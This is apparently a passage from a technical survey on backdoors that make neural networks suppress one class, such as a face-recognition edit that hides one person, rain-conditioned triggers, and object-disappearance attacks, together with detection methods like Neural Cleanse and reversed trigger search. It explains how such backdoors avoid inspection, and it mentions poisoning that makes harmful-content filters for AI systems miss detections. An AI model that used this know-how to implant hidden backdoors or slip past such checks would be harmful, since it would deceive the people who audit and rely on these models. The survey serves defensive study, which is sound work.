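A network of this kind has no fixed list of classes. It turns each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers that describe its features. It classifies two photographs as the same person if the angle between their vectors is below a threshold, and as different people otherwise. The vectors for one person's photographs form a narrow cone, and the cones for different people are almost perpendicular. The counterpart of a class's recall is the share of pairs of one person's photographs that the network matches.

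The edit removes one direction from the feature space. Let u be an arrow of length 1 that points along the middle of the victim's cone. The features of two photographs of the victim can then be written as

h_1 = a_1 u + r_1 and h_2 = a_2 u + r_2

where a_1 and a_2 measure how far each arrow extends along u, and r_1 and r_2 are the remainders, perpendicular to u. The cosine of the angle between the photographs is

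cos(h_1, h_2) = (a_1 a_2 + r_1 · r_2) / (|h_1| |h_2|)

The product a_1 a_2 is large because both arrows point mostly along u. The remainders contain the differences between the two photographs, such as pose and lighting. In a space with so many dimensions, two unrelated remainders are usually close to perpendicular, so r_1 · r_2 is near zero. Removing the component along u leaves only the remainders, so the cosine drops to about zero.

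Suppose the arrows for two photographs have length 1, each lies 30° from u, and their remainders are exactly perpendicular. Then a_1 and a_2 are both 0.866, and the cosine of the angle between the arrows is 0.866² = 0.75, so the angle is about 41°. The edit increases it to 90°. The two photographs then look as unrelated as photographs of two strangers, and the same happens to most other pairs from the cone.

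Other people lose very little, because their cones are nearly perpendicular to u. Zehavi and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen arrow has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along any given direction. Removing that part barely changes its angle to other arrows. By the same argument, people whose cones lie close to the victim's should lose more.

The researchers tested the edit separately on ten celebrities, with 100 trials for each. The edited network failed to match 97.02% to 98.31% of the pairs of photographs of the chosen person. On a standard test with other people's faces, the unedited network was right on 99.35% of pairs. Accuracy fell by at most 0.10 percentage points after any of the ten edits, and sometimes rose slightly.

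When Zehavi and colleagues applied all ten edits to one network, the failure rates stayed between 96.39% and 97.81%, and accuracy on other people was still 98.87%. They also repeated the single edit on randomly chosen people, with two versions of the network and two test sets, and failure rates ranged from 97.4% to 99.5%. The higher rates came from the test set of lookalikes, which requires a stricter angle threshold, so a scattered pair fails more easily.

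The network outputs "different people" for a failed pair. If it compares a camera image with a gallery of known faces, the victim will usually match nobody, and no other identity gains the lost matches. Counting over-reported identities would therefore not reveal the edit. The paper's second type of edit does produce the familiar over-prediction, because it removes the difference between two people's directions and the network then classifies them as the same person.

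In a small illustration, Zehavi and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with only three features and removed the direction of one digit. That digit's feature vectors then pointed all around a circle, while those of the other nine digits stayed in fairly compact groups. They did not measure which labels the images received, but the result suggests that an ordinary classifier that divided the circle among the remaining digits would scatter the removed digit's images across many of them.

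### Why the edit lowers the rank of the last matrix

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Training leaves small irregularities in every direction, so FaceNet's last matrix should normally have full rank, which is 512. Zehavi and colleagues make the edit by multiplying this matrix by a projection matrix that removes the output's component along u, which lowers the rank to 511. Ten such edits in different directions lower it to 502.

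The loss of rank may not be visible in any single weight. For example, a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) has rank 2. Removing the direction (1, 1) from its outputs gives the rows (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). All four numbers look ordinary, but the second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the rank is now 1.

Singular values can be used to measure this dependence. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and a removed direction has a factor of zero. Zehavi and colleagues found that the edit barely changed the other singular values, so the zero was the main trace of the edit in the weights. They also found a variant of the edit that passes a rank test, which checks for such zeros.

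The edit changes only the last layer, so it resembles a common kind of fine-tuning that retrains only that layer. A comparison with the original network would show that the last layer had changed, but not whether the change was malicious. The edit also needs no trigger, so there is no trigger for a search to find.

### A trigger that scatters labels

In triggered suppression, which wrong classes the network predicts depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding low confidence in the correct class does not ensure that the predictions spread across the other classes. Suppose the correct class is the first of three. The probabilities (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) both give it zero, so a loss that depends only on the correct class treats them as equally good. The network can therefore learn to predict whichever wrong class is easiest.

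In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) tested an earlier attack that was meant to have no particular target. Of 1,000 triggered images of one class, 890 received the same wrong label. Wu and Zhang conclude that the network moves triggered images to the nearest alternative class. An implanted suppression can therefore behave like an ordinary backdoor even if its maker never chose a target class.

*CUBA* is also the name of their own attack, short for "controlled untargeted backdoor attack". It trains on triggered images with the loss

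L = −Σ log p_k, summed over every class k except the correct one

This loss becomes very large if any wrong class has a probability near zero. It is smallest when the K − 1 wrong classes share the probability equally. In the three-class example, (0, 1, 0) has an infinite loss, while (0, 0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 1.39. Wu and Zhang also limit the size of the logits during this training, which keeps the network from giving one wrong class a very high probability. The wrong classes then have nearly equal probabilities on a triggered image, and small differences between images determine which one the network predicts.

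The reported dispersibility score measures how evenly the labels are spread across the classes. It equals 1 minus the root-mean-square deviation of the classes' shares from an even split. The table gives that deviation, calculated from the score. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs.

| Data | Triggered images mislabelled | Even share per class | Typical deviation | Clean accuracy, untampered and backdoored |
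|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 99.99% | 10% | 9.3 points | 99.58% / 99.45% |
| GTSRB, 43 classes | 99.94% | 2.3% | 1.5 points | 98.69% / 98.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 99.79% | 10% | 7.3 points | 93.91% / 93.49% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 98.84% | 1% | 2.9 points | 74.98% / 74.60% |

With ten classes, the deviation would be 30 points if all images received the same label, so the attack avoids that collapse. But the images are spread less evenly across classes than scores above 90% suggest. On CIFAR-100, the score is 97%, yet the typical deviation is almost three times the even share of 1%. No class can fall more than one point below that share, so at least one class must have received about 4% of the images.

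The score also pools the images of all true classes, so it can be high even when the trigger sends each class to a single destination. For example, a trigger that turned every class into the next one on the list would score a perfect 1. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their earlier untargeted backdoor by measuring the spread separately within each true class.

The success rate for CIFAR-100 also needs careful interpretation, because it counts every wrong label. The untampered network already mislabelled 25% of clean images, so the trigger accounts for about 74 of the 98.84 percentage points. This is nearly all of the network's original 75% accuracy.

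A narrower version of the attack draws the wrong labels from only five or two classes near the correct one. On CIFAR-10, the five-class and two-class versions both mislabelled at least 99.7% of triggered images, and they spread the wrong labels more evenly across the permitted classes than the full version did. With two permitted classes, each class's share typically differed from 50% by 1.6 points.

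Wu and Zhang's trigger disturbs every class, so their attack does not meet the definition of class suppression. Extending their result to a single victim class requires a modest inference, because the loss treats each image according to its own correct class. Depending on the training, images of the victim class could then be assigned to one other label, a few or nearly all of them. A classifier with only two labels can assign them only to the other one, and Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that filters that screen requests to AI systems for harmful content are vulnerable to poisoning that causes missed detections.

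### A trigger that works only in the rain

A trigger can be made to affect only some images of the victim class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, built backdoors that activate only when the trigger appears together with a second, harmless feature. The trigger was a small white square. The second feature was rain in photographs of traffic signs, and a smile, an open mouth or glasses in photographs of faces.

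The network learns the combination because triggered images in its training data carry a false label if they have the second feature and the correct label otherwise. Neither the square nor the rain alone predicts the false label, so a network that fits the data has to respond to both together.

The table shows how often images received the attacker's target label when Ma and colleagues could change only the training data. The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the experiment covered 200 people.

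| Data and second feature | Both present | Second feature only | Trigger only | Clean accuracy, untampered and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, black paper | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 99.1% / 98.7% |
| GTSRB signs, rain | 98.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 98.2% / 97.5% |
| CelebA faces, smile | 92.6% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 97.6% / 95.4% |
| CelebA faces, open mouth | 93.8% | 4.7% | 8.2% | 96.5% / 96.1% |
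| CelebA faces, glasses | 98.4% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 96.7% / 95.9% |

Control over the training process made the backdoors more precise, with a success rate of at least 97.9% for each of the five features and false activations below 3%.

All successful attacks in these experiments lead to one target class, as in an ordinary backdoor, but they differ in which inputs reveal the attack. Suppose an inspector has found the right trigger and adds it to test photographs of traffic signs, 5% of which show rain. At the rates in the table, the trigger would change about 5% of the labels through rainy images and another 1% through false activations. Accuracy would fall by about six points, and the inspector might dismiss the trigger as harmless even though the classifier fails on nearly every rainy image that contains it.

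Ma and colleagues' main experiments affect all classes, so they are not class suppression. But they also limited the backdoor on traffic signs to chosen source classes, from one up to all 43. Signs of other classes kept their correct labels even when the trigger and rain were both present. The success rate stayed above 85% with few source classes and rose with more. With a single source class, this fully meets the definition of triggered suppression, where condition C is "trigger and rain".

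The second feature also has to be something the network can recognise. In a test on 25,331 photographs of skin conditions, the second feature was a patient age under 55, which is hard to judge from a patch of skin. The backdoor succeeded on only 75.9% of the intended images and misfired on 16.3% of triggered images from older patients. When the researchers also trained the network to estimate age, success rose to 90.8% and misfires fell to 7.6%. This suggests that for a backdoor to depend on such a condition, the network needs features that carry information about it, even when the official task does not require that information.

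### Objects that an object detector stops reporting

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. Unlike a classifier, it can also treat a region as background and output nothing for it. *ODPure* (2026) therefore separates backdoors that keep the box but change its label from those that remove the whole detection. A third kind of backdoor creates boxes where there is no object.

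Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced the object disappearance attack in *BadDet*. In their example, a trigger near a person makes an object detector miss the person, which could cause a fatal accident if the detector is in a self-driving car. Their training images contain the trigger on objects of one class, and the labels omit those objects, so the network learns to treat the combination of object and trigger as background. They call the vanishing class the "target class", but it is the victim class. The attack is a form of triggered class suppression because other classes should remain visible.

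The loss of one class is hard to see in mean average precision (mAP), the usual performance measure for object detectors, much as it is in overall accuracy for classifiers. mAP scores each class by combining its precision and recall at different confidence levels, then averages the scores, giving every class equal weight however common it is. If one class's score falls from 80% to zero, mAP drops by 4 points with 20 classes and by 1 point with 80. Chan and colleagues therefore judge the attack by the score of the vanishing class alone, measured on triggered images against the original list of objects.

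In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) treat object disappearance as misclassification with "background" as the target class. The effect on the logits depends on the detector's design. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, have a separate background logit that competes with the object classes through softmax. The lost objects collect in that output, but a count of reported objects doesn't include it. Others, such as FCOS and YOLO, score each class independently and report nothing when all scores are low. In these, the victim class's score can fall without any other score rising, so there may be no over-predicted output.

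Their attack adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a box overlaps a triggered object and gives a high score to the object's true class. For independently scored classes, the penalty pushes the true class's logit z down with a strength of

1 / (1 + exp(−(z − τ)))

where τ is a fixed threshold. The push is always downward and fades as the score falls. Apart from the threshold, it has the same form as the push that ordinary training exerts on an absent class, but it applies only to objects with the trigger. Once the true class's score is low, the rest of the loss determines whether the object gets a new label or becomes background.

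Dunnett and colleagues tested three object detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Their trigger makes objects of any class disappear, so the experiment is related to class suppression but is not an instance of it. The last two columns of the table cover a different attack, which Chan and colleagues designed to change an object's label.

| Object detector | Clean mAP, untampered and backdoored | Triggered objects that disappeared | Relabelling attack: new label reported | Relabelling attack: true label still reported |
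|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 / 38.0 | 97.0% | 99.5% | 75.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 / 36.1 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 44.7% |
| DINO | 50.4 / 44.4 | 97.6% | 99.3% | 58.3% |

The relabelling attack almost always produced the new label, but the object detector often also output the true label for the same object. A high attack success rate for one class therefore does not show that another class is suppressed. A classifier that gives each image one label cannot output both, but with an object detector, an inspector has to check the victim class itself. Dunnett and colleagues' own version of the attack left the true label on only 1.5% to 3.2% of triggered objects.

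On clean images, FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost about one point of mAP, while DINO lost six. A developer who knew DINO's expected mAP would probably notice that drop. The attack also requires control over the training process. Dunnett and colleagues found that poisoned data alone often produced weak or inconsistent disappearance, even when they increased the share of poisoned images.

Dunnett and colleagues also warn against treating a fall in mAP on triggered images as proof that objects have vanished, because duplicate boxes, badly placed boxes and confusion between classes lower mAP too. Luo and colleagues had relied on this kind of evidence for an earlier attack. When Dunnett and colleagues counted individual objects, they found that the attack had removed 97.9% of triggered objects in DINO but only 28.7% in FCOS and 44.4% in Faster R-CNN.

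Objects can also disappear when every object in the training data has a correct box and label. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes an attack that places the trigger only in the background of training images. The network learns to associate the trigger with background, so an object that later carries it disappears. As with an absent class, a check for missing or false labels would find nothing wrong, but the repeated pattern would still be in the images. Dunnett and colleagues found this attack much weaker than their own. With triggers of a fixed size in training, it made between 32% and 38% of triggered objects disappear.

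Ma and colleagues implanted a backdoor that makes the object detector YOLOv4 miss a person wearing a particular blue T-shirt, but again only in rain. In 100 test images that showed both the shirt and rain, the detector drew no box around the person in 87% of cases. It missed the person in 5% of images with the shirt but no rain, and in 4% of images with rain and a different shirt. Its mAP on clean images was 85.3%, about the same as for an untampered version. Testing the detector on clean photographs, or on the shirt in dry weather, would therefore not reveal the suppression.

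In one version of the attack in *Detector Collapse* (2024), a trigger makes an object detector treat every region of an image as background. This suppresses all classes at once, so a comparison between classes on triggered images would not single one out.

When a detector classifies the suppressed objects as background, no object class has to be predicted more often when the trigger is present. The backdoor may still leave a trace on images without the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors affecting whole scenes shift an object detector's predicted class frequencies even on clean images.

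## Finding suppression by testing and searching inputs

The most direct test for suppression is to run labelled examples of each class through the model and count the correct answers. Always-on suppression shows up after very few examples. If a class's normal recall is 90%, an unaffected model would miss ten out of ten with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This assumes the examples are independent, so ten frames from one video would be much weaker evidence. The evidence is also weaker when normal recall is low. For ImageNet's "desktop computer", where the best possible accuracy is about 30%, an unaffected model would miss all ten about 2.8% of the time.

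Partial suppression is harder to distinguish from chance errors. Suppose a suppressed class's recall has fallen from 90% to 40%, and an inspector flags any class with five or fewer correct answers on ten test examples. This rule flags the suppressed class 83% of the time and a normal class 0.16% of the time. With 1,000 classes, it would flag one or two normal ones by chance, so the inspector should retest flagged classes on new examples.

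A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted label, and each cell counts the examples with that combination. The victim's row shows which labels the model gave to its misclassified examples, and the column totals show how often the model predicts each label.

An inspector without labels can still look for a suppressed class by counting how often the model predicts each one. If 1,000 classes are equally common among 10,000 images, the model should predict each class about ten times. The chance that it never predicts a given normal class is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%, and the chance that it misses at least one of 1,000 normal classes is about 4.5%. The count is weak evidence unless the inspector knows roughly how common each class is among the images.

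Researchers had suggested a related check for ordinary backdoors, looking for a label that accounts for too many of the model's wrong predictions on normal inputs. Wang, Yao and colleagues found in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that this check consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic sign classifier.

### Why random tests miss triggers

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in one victim-class image in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 random images of the class include at least one with the trigger is

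1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 images. Even then, the inspector would probably not notice anything, because at 90% normal recall those images produce about 3,000 ordinary mistakes, and the trigger adds about three.

### Absent or merely outscored

When a labelled test reveals a missing class, the model's other outputs can help explain why. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, compared models that had never seen a class with models that had learned it and then gone through class unlearning. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch without automobiles, it labelled most automobiles "truck".

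They turned this into a test based on the logit of the nearest remaining class. For each remaining class, they trained a yes-or-no rule that uses only that class's logit to decide whether an image belongs to the class. They applied each rule to images of the removed class. The nearest class is the one whose rule accepts the most of these images, averaged over several retrained models. The table gives the share that the nearest class's rule accepted.

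| Data | Removed class | Nearest class | Trained without the class | After ten earlier unlearning methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 3 | 74.6% | 5.4% to 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Automobile | Truck | 90.1% | 6.5% to 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Beaver | Shrew | 74.9% | 4.5% to 56.8% |

Recall could not have distinguished these models, because eight of the ten methods in the main CIFAR-10 experiments reduced it to zero, as did training without the class.

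The test should also distinguish a class the model never learned from one whose logit has been lowered, although Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not try that case. Suppose a normal model gives a photograph of a car a logit of 9 for "automobile" and 5 for "truck", while real trucks get about 10 for "truck". If someone lowers the "automobile" bias by 6, the car's logits become 3 and 5, and the model labels it "truck". But 5 is low for a truck, so the truck rule would probably reject the car. A model that never learned to tell cars from trucks would have the same confusion matrix, but it would give the car a "truck" logit close to 10.

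The test requires images of the suppressed class, access to the logits, and at least one reference model trained without the class. It is better at ruling out absence than at proving it, because a model that once knew the class well can still score high. Among the earlier methods, plain fine-tuning came closest to retraining, with 76.7% on CIFAR-10, and the researchers' own unlearning method reached 83.6%.

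### Reconstructing a trigger

An inspector who has the weights can search for a trigger even if the test data contains none. Trigger inversion does this by using gradient descent to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed.

Neural Cleanse, an influential early method, takes each class in turn as a possible target t and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give label t to images of all the other classes. A mask m and a pattern p describe the patch. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered image is

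x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A mask value of 0 leaves a pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. In simplified form, the search is to

minimise Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ |m|

over m and p. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for label t, summed over the clean images. The second is a penalty on the total size of the mask. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of backdoor forensics, describes how the method gradually raises this penalty to find a small trigger.

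The method searches once for each class, then runs an outlier test on the mask sizes. If nine masks cover between 60 and 90 pixels and the tenth covers only 9, the tenth class is probably the target of a backdoor. An implanted trigger already moves images of every other class to the target, so the smallest patch that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The other classes have no such trigger, so they should need larger masks. The test assumes that most classes are not targets, because otherwise a small mask would not stand out.

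A mask and pattern can represent a sticker, but not every kind of trigger. *BEAGLE* shows that an inversion method that works against one kind of attack can fail against another, such as one that slightly warps the whole image. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reviews a multi-year US research programme on backdoor detection. It found inversion quite effective in suitable cases, which covered more than half of the programme's datasets, but it also reports that the searches need a lot of computing and careful tuning. They struggle when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger looks like a normal part of the data.

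### Searching every pair of classes

Neural Cleanse's basic search assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) drops this assumption and searches each pair of source and target classes separately. This is closer to class suppression, because a backdoor with a single source class suppresses that class.

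For each pair (s, t), the search starts with a blank pattern v added to every clean image of class s. It then changes v step by step to raise the average probability of t. It stops when a chosen share of the images, such as 80%, receives label t, and records the size of v. Xiang and colleagues use the reciprocal, r = 1/size, so a suspiciously small pattern gives a large r.

To decide how large is too large, they estimate what r looks like for normal pairs. They assume a single target class, which can belong to at most K − 1 pairs. They therefore set aside the K − 1 largest values and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the other (K − 1)². The fit allows for the fact that some of the values set aside may also be normal. If G(r) is the fitted probability that a normal pair stays at or below r, the probability that the largest of all K(K − 1) values would reach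 r_max by chance is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

A common threshold for an alarm is p below 0.05. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, which is 90 for ten classes. If one normal pair exceeds r_max with probability 0.001, at least one of 90 does so with probability 0.086, which is too high for an alarm. If the probability for one pair is 0.0001, the probability for at least one of 90 is 0.009, which is low enough for an alarm.

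Some classes are naturally easy to confuse, so a small pattern may be enough to make a model label a cat as a dog. When a model already labels some unaltered images of class s as t, Xiang and colleagues estimate how large a pattern would account for that confusion. They add this amount to the measured size, which makes a false alarm less likely. A search for suppression needs a similar correction, since a small pattern can stop a model from recognizing a naturally difficult class.

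### Maximum logits and natural features

Other detectors need no example images. Maximum-logit detection looks for the input that gives each class its highest possible logit, and raises an alarm if one class's maximum is unusually high. For a linear classifier with inputs y of length 1, the dot product w_k · y is largest when y points in the same direction as w_k, so the maximum is the length of w_k. For a deep network, finding the maximum requires a search by gradient ascent. A variant called maximum-margin detection maximises the difference between the class's logit and the highest other logit.

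A class can score highly without being a target because its natural features are distinctive. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) addresses this by steering the search away from each class's natural features. Any score that remains must come from something else, possibly a trigger.

They derive the idea for a linear classifier in which each normal class's row is a weighted sum of its own training examples. The target class's row also contains part of a triggered image from another class. Suppose a normal class has examples along the first axis and the row (4, 0, 0), while the target class has examples along the second axis, a trigger along the third, and the row (0, 3, 1). The maximum logits for unit-length inputs are 4 and √10 ≈ 3.2, so the normal class looks more suspicious. Restricting the search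 to inputs perpendicular to each class's own examples changes the maxima to 0 and 1, so the target class looks more suspicious.

A deep network does not separate features this neatly. Yang and colleagues therefore use a few clean images of each class, usually ten, to learn which features the network relies on to recognise it. They then add a penalty to the detector's objective. For maximum-margin detection, the search is to

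minimise −(z_t − max over k ≠ t of z_k) + λ C_t

over the input. Here C_t is the average cosine similarity between the input's features and the natural features of class t, with negative similarities counted as zero. The same penalty works with Neural Cleanse and with the pair search.

### Results on a single victim class

One attack in their experiments is very close to class suppression. The trigger changes the label of images from one source class, while triggered training images of the other classes keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore the trigger on those classes. If the remaining errors stay within the margin ε, this is triggered suppression in which the network assigns all lost images to one class.

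The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Each number comes from ten models, with five runs of the detector on each. A detection counts only if the detector also names the correct target class.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Patch | Faint chessboard | One pixel | Blended pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 48% | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Neural Cleanse with penalty | 70% | 66% | 54% | 38% | 74% |
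| Pair search | 62% | 12% | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| Pair search with penalty | 72% | 16% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Maximum margin | 86% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| Maximum margin with penalty | 96% | 70% | 66% | 94% | 78% |

The penalty improved detection in every case. Maximum-margin detection improved most, and its false-alarm rate on clean models fell from 14% to 4%. The pair search depends heavily on the assumed form of the trigger. It looks for a pattern added to the whole image, which suits the chessboard and the single pixel, but it usually missed the patch. Each figure is based on only ten models, so one model changes it by ten percentage points and small differences mean little.

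On two other datasets, maximum-margin detection with the penalty gave false alarms in 12% and 14% of trials with clean models. With the penalty, maximum-logit detection found 46% of the single-pixel attacks in the table, compared with 94% for maximum-margin detection.

These results are encouraging for one form of class suppression, but the detectors succeed by finding the class that gains the images (the target class). Only the pair search also identifies the class that loses them. Newer work also focuses on the target class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the penalty to language models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It searches for a trigger for each possible target class, using about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's task.

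### How well detection rates carry over

Yang and colleagues tested detectors using the lowest share of poisoned training data that still produced an effective backdoor, and some older detectors did much worse than their original papers had reported. UNICORN had detected 95% of patch backdoors with 5% of the data poisoned, but it detected 54% with 0.1% poisoned. Another older detector, BTI-DBF, flagged every clean model as backdoored until Yang and colleagues changed its decision rule.

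In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, including methods that clean training data or repair models. They found that 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most did not discuss what happens when the model is clean.

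Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Results on small datasets often did not hold on ImageNet, and some methods did not finish within ten hours. In a separate test, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors found effective patch backdoors but missed effective ones from Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned images all have correct labels. The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates what some defences can do.

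A suppressed class is hardest to notice among 1,000 classes, where these defences have been tested least. False alarms on clean models matter even more, because some classes have low recall even when nobody has tampered with the model.

### A class that is too easy to leave

Triggered suppression makes it easy to move images out of the victim class, but not necessarily into any particular other class. For example, with ten equally common classes, a trigger might scatter the victim's images evenly over the other nine, a one-class version of *CUBA*'s scattering. When Neural Cleanse tests one of those nine, say "dog", as a target, it uses images from all the classes except "dog". The trigger affects only the victim's images, which make up a ninth of these, and only a ninth of the victim's images are then classified as "dog". The trigger therefore succeeds on 1/81 of the images, or about 1.2%,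 which is too few for the search to identify it as a trigger for "dog".

The pair search does better, but its success rate is usually still too low. With the victim as the source and "dog" as the target, the trigger succeeds on a ninth of the images (11%), far below the 80% at which the search stops. Even with only two destinations, each gets about 50%. The pair search works as intended only when nearly all lost images go to one class. In that case, the success rate in Neural Cleanse's basic search is still only 11%, because the victim supplies only a ninth of its images.

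Always-on suppression lowers a class's logit and makes the class hard to reach, so its smallest mask should be unusually large and its maximum margin unusually small. Lowering the class's bias by 3, for example, reduces its margin by exactly 3 on every input, and so reduces its maximum margin by 3. The usual outlier tests would miss this because they flag only the opposite pattern of small masks and large margins. An inspector could check for outliers at both ends of the range, although this is an inference that Yang and colleagues did not test. If examples of the class are available, measuring recall on them would be easier.

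### Reversing the search

To find triggered suppression directly, an inspector can search for a pattern that drives images out of a class without specifying where they should go. Let x_1, …, x_n be images of the suspected victim v that the model labels correctly. The reversed search looks for a pattern δ to

minimise (1/n) Σ max(0, z_v(x_i + δ) − max over k ≠ v of z_k(x_i + δ)) + λ |δ|

The difference inside the sum is the victim class's lead, meaning its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If an image of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the lead is 2. The search can remove it by lowering the "cat" logit, raising the "dog" logit, or both. Once the lead reaches zero, the image adds nothing to the sum, and the search works on the remaining images. The class with the highest other logit can differ between images, so a trigger that sends images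 to several classes does as well as one that sends them all to the same class. The inspector repeats the search for each class and looks for one with an unusually small trigger pattern.

In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) used the first part of this objective to attack ordinary networks, seeking a single pattern that makes a network fail on chosen classes and work on the rest. They did not test this approach on networks with implanted suppression, so the claim that it would detect suppression is an inference from the forward search's success at finding ordinary backdoors.

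The reversed search requires images of the victim class. If the inspector has only unlabelled images, they can use the ones the model assigns to that class, as Xiang and colleagues suggest for their own search. This works for triggered suppression because it doesn't affect how the model classifies clean images. An inspector with no suitable images might try to reconstruct some from the model.

The reversed search also takes less computing than testing every pair:

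| Classes | Reversed searches, one per victim | Pair searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

If each search took one minute on one processor, searching 1,000 victims would take about 17 hours, and searching 999,000 pairs would take almost two years. Every other form of trigger, such as a patch, a faint pattern or a colour filter, requires another round of searches. A trigger that also depends on a second condition, such as rain, is even harder to find.

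### False alarms from ordinary networks

Finding a pattern that stops a classifier from assigning images to a class does not prove that anyone implanted it. Networks that nobody has tampered with are also vulnerable to adversarial patterns, which are small changes to an input that cause mistakes. A pattern is called universal if it works on many images.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, computed a separate universal pattern for each class of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Each pattern changed pixels by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, yet cut its class's accuracy to around 10% or less. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the reversed search succeeded would therefore flag all ten classes of a clean network.

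A pattern that harms one class much more than the others isn't necessarily an implanted trigger, because ordinary networks can have selective patterns too. Patterns computed only from one class's images usually harm the other classes as well. When Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern from five CIFAR-100 classes, those classes lost 63 points of accuracy and the rest lost 54. But they obtained much more selective patterns from ordinary networks after adding a second term that rewards correct labels on the other classes.

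| Network and data | Classes under attack | Their accuracy before | Points they lost | Points other classes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Seven of ten | 90.8% | 81.3 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | Five of 100 | 65.2% | 49.0 | 16.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Three kinds of aircraft | 86.0% | 78.7 | 16.1 |

These experiments show that selectivity alone is weak evidence of tampering. The attacks targeted groups of classes, so the results do not establish exactly how selective a pattern against one class can be.

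A clean reference model helps because the definition of suppression compares two models on the same triggered inputs. If the reference also fails on a pattern, the pattern is probably an ordinary weakness. But an ordinary weakness can also have little effect on a reference model with a different design or training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an aircraft pattern computed for the network VGG-16 lowered accuracy on aircraft by 40 points in the closely related VGG-19, but by only 2 in ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist universal patterns, and a pattern meant to harm all classes lowered its accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.0%. The same kind of pattern lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%.

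Another possible test is to check whether a pattern works on images that the search did not use. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) computes a pattern from one image, after adding a step that makes the classifier less sensitive to noise. In backdoored models, patterns for the target class also worked on other images, while patterns for normal classes barely did. A reversed version could compute a pattern from one victim-class image and try it on the rest. The search must use only one image, because ordinary patterns computed from many images also work on new ones.

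The class that the misclassified images end up in is poor evidence of an attack. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports that universal patterns made without a chosen target generally push most images towards one class anyway. If the reversed search turns most trucks into airplanes, this may be ordinary network behaviour rather than an attacker's choice.

The size of the pattern may be the most useful measure, but it matters how the inspector calculates it. Benz and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change but allowed every pixel to change, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. Restricting the reversed search to small patches might therefore separate implanted stickers from ordinary patterns, though it would miss faint triggers that cover the whole image.

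### Checking object detectors without a trigger

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published DistScan, a detection method based on the shift in an object detector's class frequencies on clean images. It does not require access to the detector's weights or search for a trigger.

An object detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then discards duplicates. DistScan counts the predicted classes before the duplicates go, ignoring boxes with almost no confidence. It converts the counts into shares and compares them with each class's share of the objects in the training data. The distance between the two sets of shares, P and Q, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

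JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_k log(P_k / M_k) + ½ Σ Q_k log(Q_k / M_k)

where M_k is the average of P_k and Q_k. It is zero when the shares match and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when they have no class in common. A value above a threshold raises an alarm.

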